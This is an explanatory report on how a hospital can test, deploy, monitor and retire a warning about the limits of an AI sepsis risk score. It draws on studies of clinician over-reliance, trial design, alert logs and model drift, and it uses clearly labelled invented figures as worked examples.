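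Someone has to decide the right response to each case in advance. One senior doctor's opinion isn't enough, because doctors given the same information in Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive care room prescribed widely different doses. A panel that sees the full record, including the drug chart, would set a better standard.

Participants in the test should be the people who will use the score. Jabbour and colleagues compared showing harmful predictions with withholding them and found larger effects among nurse practitioners and physician assistants than among physicians. A warning tested only on physicians may therefore work differently for ward nurses.

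A rise in average accuracy can hide cases where a model's answers mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. The researchers therefore reported two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

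It also helps to include a group that sees no score. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background where physicians couldn't see it, they made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Many of the errors that look like over-reliance would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

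### Measuring decisions and time

Clinicians' stated trust in a score can be a misleading guide to how they use it, though it is easier to measure. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, with 10 correct and 11 wrong AI recommendations. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that participants could tell good advice from bad well enough to be safe.

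Ratings of usefulness are also a poor test of a warning, because staff may praise one that leaves their decisions unchanged. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis. They found no correlation between how useful a doctor found the AI's explanations and how closely that doctor's doses followed the explained advice.

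The main measure should be whether the clinician chose the right response, and the second should be how long the choice took. Clinicians' attitudes can help explain a disappointing result, but only five of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues measured attitudes as well as clinicians' performance and their decisions about the AI's advice.

Some researchers ask clinicians for a decision before showing the AI's advice, then let them revise it, to measure how often the advice changes their decisions. When Festor and colleagues did this, doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials. But deciding first can reduce over-reliance, which distorts the results, so a test for the ward should show the score from the start, as the real screen does.

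The other problem is the time limit. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the two groups also saw different cases, so nobody can separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the cases. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. On a ward, failing to decide in time is different from deciding against the advice, so the hospital should count it separately.

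### Weighing the gain against the harm

Suppose the hospital runs the test and gets the results below. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the clinician chose the panel's response.

| Invented results | Score alone | Score with warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score is wrong because of a beta blocker | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| Score is right | 80% | 77% | −3 points |

The gain is five times the loss, but the loss affects more patients. If the gap applies to 10% of cases, showing the warning to everyone changes overall accuracy by

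(0.10 × 15) − (0.90 × 3) = 1.5 − 2.7 = −1.2 percentage points

Accuracy falls from 76.5% to 75.3%. The gain and the loss cancel out when 3 / (15 + 3), or about 17%, of cases have the gap. Below that share, a warning on every screen causes more wrong decisions than it prevents.

In the best case, the software shows the warning only where it applies, so the loss disappears and accuracy rises by 0.10 × 15, or 1.5 points. If incomplete medicine lists cause the software to miss a fifth of the patients on beta blockers and wrongly show the warning for 5% of the others, the gain falls to about 1.1 points. Staff might also take the lack of a warning as reassurance. The group with warnings should therefore see some cases without one, so that the hospital can check whether decisions on those cases get worse.

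The mix of cases in the test can easily mislead. Researchers often include far more wrong advice than clinicians would normally meet, as Choudhury and colleagues did, because otherwise they would need a huge number of cases. If half the invented cases had the gap, the warning would look like a clear success, raising average accuracy from 62.5% to 68.5%. The hospital has to report results separately for cases with and without the gap, and weight them by how common each kind is on the ward.

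Measuring accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. At the ward's alert threshold, catching one case of sepsis is worth about 5.7 false alarms. If each extra right decision catches a case of sepsis and each lost one leads only to a needless response, the break-even share falls from 17% to about 3%, and showing the warning to everyone is worthwhile. If the lost decisions are also missed cases of sepsis, the break-even share stays at 17%. The hospital therefore needs to know which mistakes the warning causes as well as how many.

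A small test will probably detect the benefit but miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain, the hospital needs about 170 decisions in each group. To detect the 3-point loss, it needs about 2,900, and more in practice because each clinician makes several of the decisions. With 200 decisions per group on cases where the score is right, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −11 to +5 points. The hospital could accurately report "no significant harm" from that result, but this would be a poor reason to put the warning on every screen.

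### What written cases can establish

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a disclosure test depend on what researchers disclose and measure. The researchers surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine physicians about MedAssist, a fictional AI tool. Their design, SMART (sequential multiple assignment randomized trial), split a story into steps and randomly varied each one. The patient in the story was a 33-year-old woman who might need either a prescription for depression or a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some physicians read five sentences about MedAssist. Others read ten, which also covered where it was built and trained, the data used, and its AUC.

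The longer description had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how much they thought the tool improved care. Average confidence in the decision, one of the three main questions, was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale with the longer description, but this difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

The study is good evidence that adding background facts does little for confidence, but it does not show that physicians ignore disclosures. The extra sentences contained the kind of information a buyer wants, and none of them told physicians when MedAssist was likely to be wrong or what to do about it. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about a warning such as "Takes a beta blocker: score probably too low". The main outcomes were also the physicians' own ratings, and the researchers did not score the decisions as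 right or wrong.

The kind of decision seemed to matter, though this result was exploratory. Physicians given the prescription case trusted MedAssist less and relied more on their own examination than those given the referral case. A hospital that tests a sepsis warning on decisions about extra observations should therefore not assume it will work the same way for decisions about antibiotics.

Written cases are well suited to testing whether staff understand a warning, whether they choose the right action, and whether the warning makes them doubt scores it doesn't apply to. Researchers can include dangerous errors without putting patients at risk, and can give everyone the same case, which is impossible on a ward. But as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues point out, the patient in a written case doesn't get better or worse in response to treatment. Participants also know that someone is watching,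 and they have no other patients waiting. A good result therefore shows that the warning can work when people read it. Live testing is needed to find out whether they still read it the fiftieth time they see it, at 4 a.m.

### From a silent run to a randomised trial

The first live use should be small. DECIDE-AI, an international guideline published in 2022, covers how to report such early studies. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) places it at the pilot stage, before a full trial. Researchers who follow it report how they trained users, how often staff used the system, and when and why staff departed from its advice. They also report errors, harms, and any changes they made to the system during the study. DECIDE-AI treats users, as well as patients, as study participants, which suits a disclosure because a disclosure affects the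 user first. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, so a badly designed study can still comply with it.

An American trial of opioid safety offers a useful model for the whole sequence. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, describe these steps:

1. Four focus groups and six individual sessions with clinicians, to improve the design.
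2. A four-month silent run in every practice, in which the software recorded when alerts would have appeared but showed them to nobody.
3. Four months of live use in two practices, with interviews.
4. A randomised trial across 181 practices, comparing usual care, a flag for high-risk patients, and the flag with added prompts.

A silent run of the beta blocker warning would show how often the warning would appear on each ward, and whether it picked out the right patients, before any nurse had to read it.

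The alerts in the opioid trial include a document on the model's error rates and main limitations. But the trial does not compare alerts with and without that document, so the results, due by mid-2027, won't show whether disclosing the limitations helped. A test of that question on the invented ward must give both groups the same score and vary only the warning.

The opioid trial randomises whole practices rather than patients. The ward test should similarly randomise whole wards, because a nurse who learns about beta blockers from one patient's screen will remember it for the next patient. If every ward will eventually get the warning, the hospital can introduce it in stages, in random order. The wards still waiting serve as the comparison, provided the analysis allows for changes over time, such as a winter rise in infections.

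Deaths from sepsis would be too rare to be the main outcome. Among 1,000 patients, the invented score misses perhaps four cases of sepsis in people on beta blockers. Overdoses were also too rare for Gellad and colleagues, so they chose safer prescribing as their main measure. The ward could measure how often staff promptly assess patients with a warning and how often they still act on correct alerts.

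Randomising inside the record software is practical. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development to implementation to evaluation* how Emory Healthcare used standard Epic tools to build a trial of a sepsis algorithm into its record system, covering six emergency departments and 17 intensive care units.

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at NYU Langone Health used A/B tests to compare versions of existing alerts. One alert reminded nurses to order flu vaccines. Nurses thought they needed a doctor's signature, so the team added a line saying they didn't. In a randomised comparison, the alert appeared 23.1 times per patient per day with the new wording and 23.6 times with the old. The team then found that nurses were dismissing the alert without realising that it would come back. They removed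 the "dismiss" button, added better response options and switched the alert off in unsuitable units, which cut the figure to 7.3.

The team did not randomise these later changes, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large fall. In a second set of experiments, on an alert about helping patients stop smoking, neither three different messages nor added pictures significantly changed how often doctors acted. If a disclosure fails, the hospital should probably check when it appears and what staff can do in response before rewording it.

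The smoking experiment also shows why the hospital needs figures from before the launch. Doctors in one group of practices had acted on 26% of the original alerts, compared with 21% in the other two groups. Without those earlier figures, the first group's new message would have seemed more effective than it was.

### Logging what staff do next

Once the warning is in routine use, the software should record each time it appears, along with the score, the versions of the model and the warning, and what staff do next. It can show whether the nurse opened the drug chart, repeated the observations or called a doctor, but not whether anyone read the warning.

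*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* applied this method to 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 28% of alerts that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test and 55% of those that recommended a medicine. The alerts concerned different problems, so the recommendations may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern fits the advice to end each warning with an action.

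Quick dismissals are easy to find in a log. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied 66,049 alerts about urinary catheters at a hospital in Singapore. Doctors dismissed 13% in under a second, too fast to have read them, and 73% in under three seconds. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.4 seconds by the 60th. But the same alert returned whenever a doctor reopened the patient's record, so some of the quick dismissals came from doctors who had already read it. The hospital should therefore look separately at each nurse's first response to a warning for each patient.

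Clinicians are sometimes right to leave a warning unheeded. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a live system that marked possible problems in red. When a visit ended with the diagnosis still marked red, reviewers found a diagnostic error 46% of the time, compared with 21% when it was green. Unresolved red marks were a good way to choose charts for review, although more than half of those diagnoses contained no error. Clinicians using the system also learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Ward staff might likewise start checking for beta blockers unprompted, and this benefit would not appear in a log that counted only actions taken after the warning.

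The log can reveal several signs of failure, some of which have more than one possible cause.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff treat patients on beta blockers just as they did before the launch | They don't notice the warning, it gives no clear action, or they already allowed for the drug | Recent cases, with the staff involved |
| Staff dismiss the warning within a second | Habit, or they have already read it for this patient | First appearances only |
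| Staff depart from the score more often in patients the warning does not concern | The warning has made them distrust the whole score | Whether those departures were right |
| Staff respond less to worrying signs when no warning appears | They take its absence as reassurance | Missed sepsis among these patients |

The third and fourth signs can't appear in a log that covers only patients with a warning, so the hospital has to record decisions for patients without one too. It should also review the charts of patients who developed sepsis without an alert or a warning, because an override report contains only the warnings that appeared.

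Written reasons for overriding a warning are useful when staff give them. A comment such as "stopped bisoprolol last week" shows that the medicine list is out of date. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise such comments, which may help if there are thousands.

### Revising and retiring warnings

Every warning needs an owner, a named person who must act when the warning stops being true. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a clinical owner for each AI tool, an oversight group, and a log of versions and changes. It also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use instead of relying on the supplier's. For the ward sepsis score, the clinical lead could own the warnings and an analyst could run the checks.

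A new version of the model, a new device or data source, a different mix of patients, or a change in how staff work should prompt an immediate review. Changes in how staff work are easy to miss because the software stays the same. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a Mayo Clinic team investigated an alert about isolating infectious patients after overrides rose sharply in April 2023. They found no fault in the alert's logic. The hospital system had ended universal masking at about that time, and bedside nurses were receiving an alert that they thought the infection control team should handle. The investigators recommended sending it only to that team, and concluded that every alert still needs an owner after launch.

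The hospital also needs to look for gradual change, or drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two limits in advance, one that starts an investigation and one that suspends the tool. It cites a study in which performance declined in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but cautions that this does not predict how many clinical tools will get worse. Retraining is one possible response once someone has found the cause.

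Checking the score alone isn't enough. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can remain accurate while its benefit disappears, for example because staff no longer act on its alerts. They distinguish between monitoring the model, monitoring patients' outcomes, and running trials that can show whether the model changed those outcomes. A disclosure needs to make the same distinction, because a warning can look false when staff acted on it and prevented the predicted outcome.

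Suppose that, according to the warning, about 18 in 100 patients like this develop sepsis, but over a year only 40 of 400 do (invented figures). The observed rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%, so the warning's 18% no longer matches the data. The warning may be out of date, or staff may have read it and prevented sepsis with early antibiotics. If these patients now receive antibiotics sooner than before, prevention is a plausible explanation, and removing the warning could bring the missed cases back. A safer test would be to remove it from a few randomly chosen wards and monitor them closely.

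The decision is easier if the developer adds medicines to the inputs, because the new score may already allow for the beta blocker. A patient with a true risk of 12% would then correctly score 12%, but a nurse following the old warning would respond as if to an alert. The hospital should suspend the warning on the day the new version starts, provided the silent run has shown that predicted and actual risks agree in patients on beta blockers. If they still differ, the warning needs new figures.

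Warnings about limited evidence also need an end date. "Too few sepsis cases (20) to know how well the score works" should not stay on the screen for dialysis patients after the hospital has collected 200 cases. The owner can give each warning a review date and have the software notify the safety committee if that date passes. The committee should keep a dated copy of every warning it removes, with the reason for removal and the model version, so staff can restore the warning if the hospital has to return to the old score.
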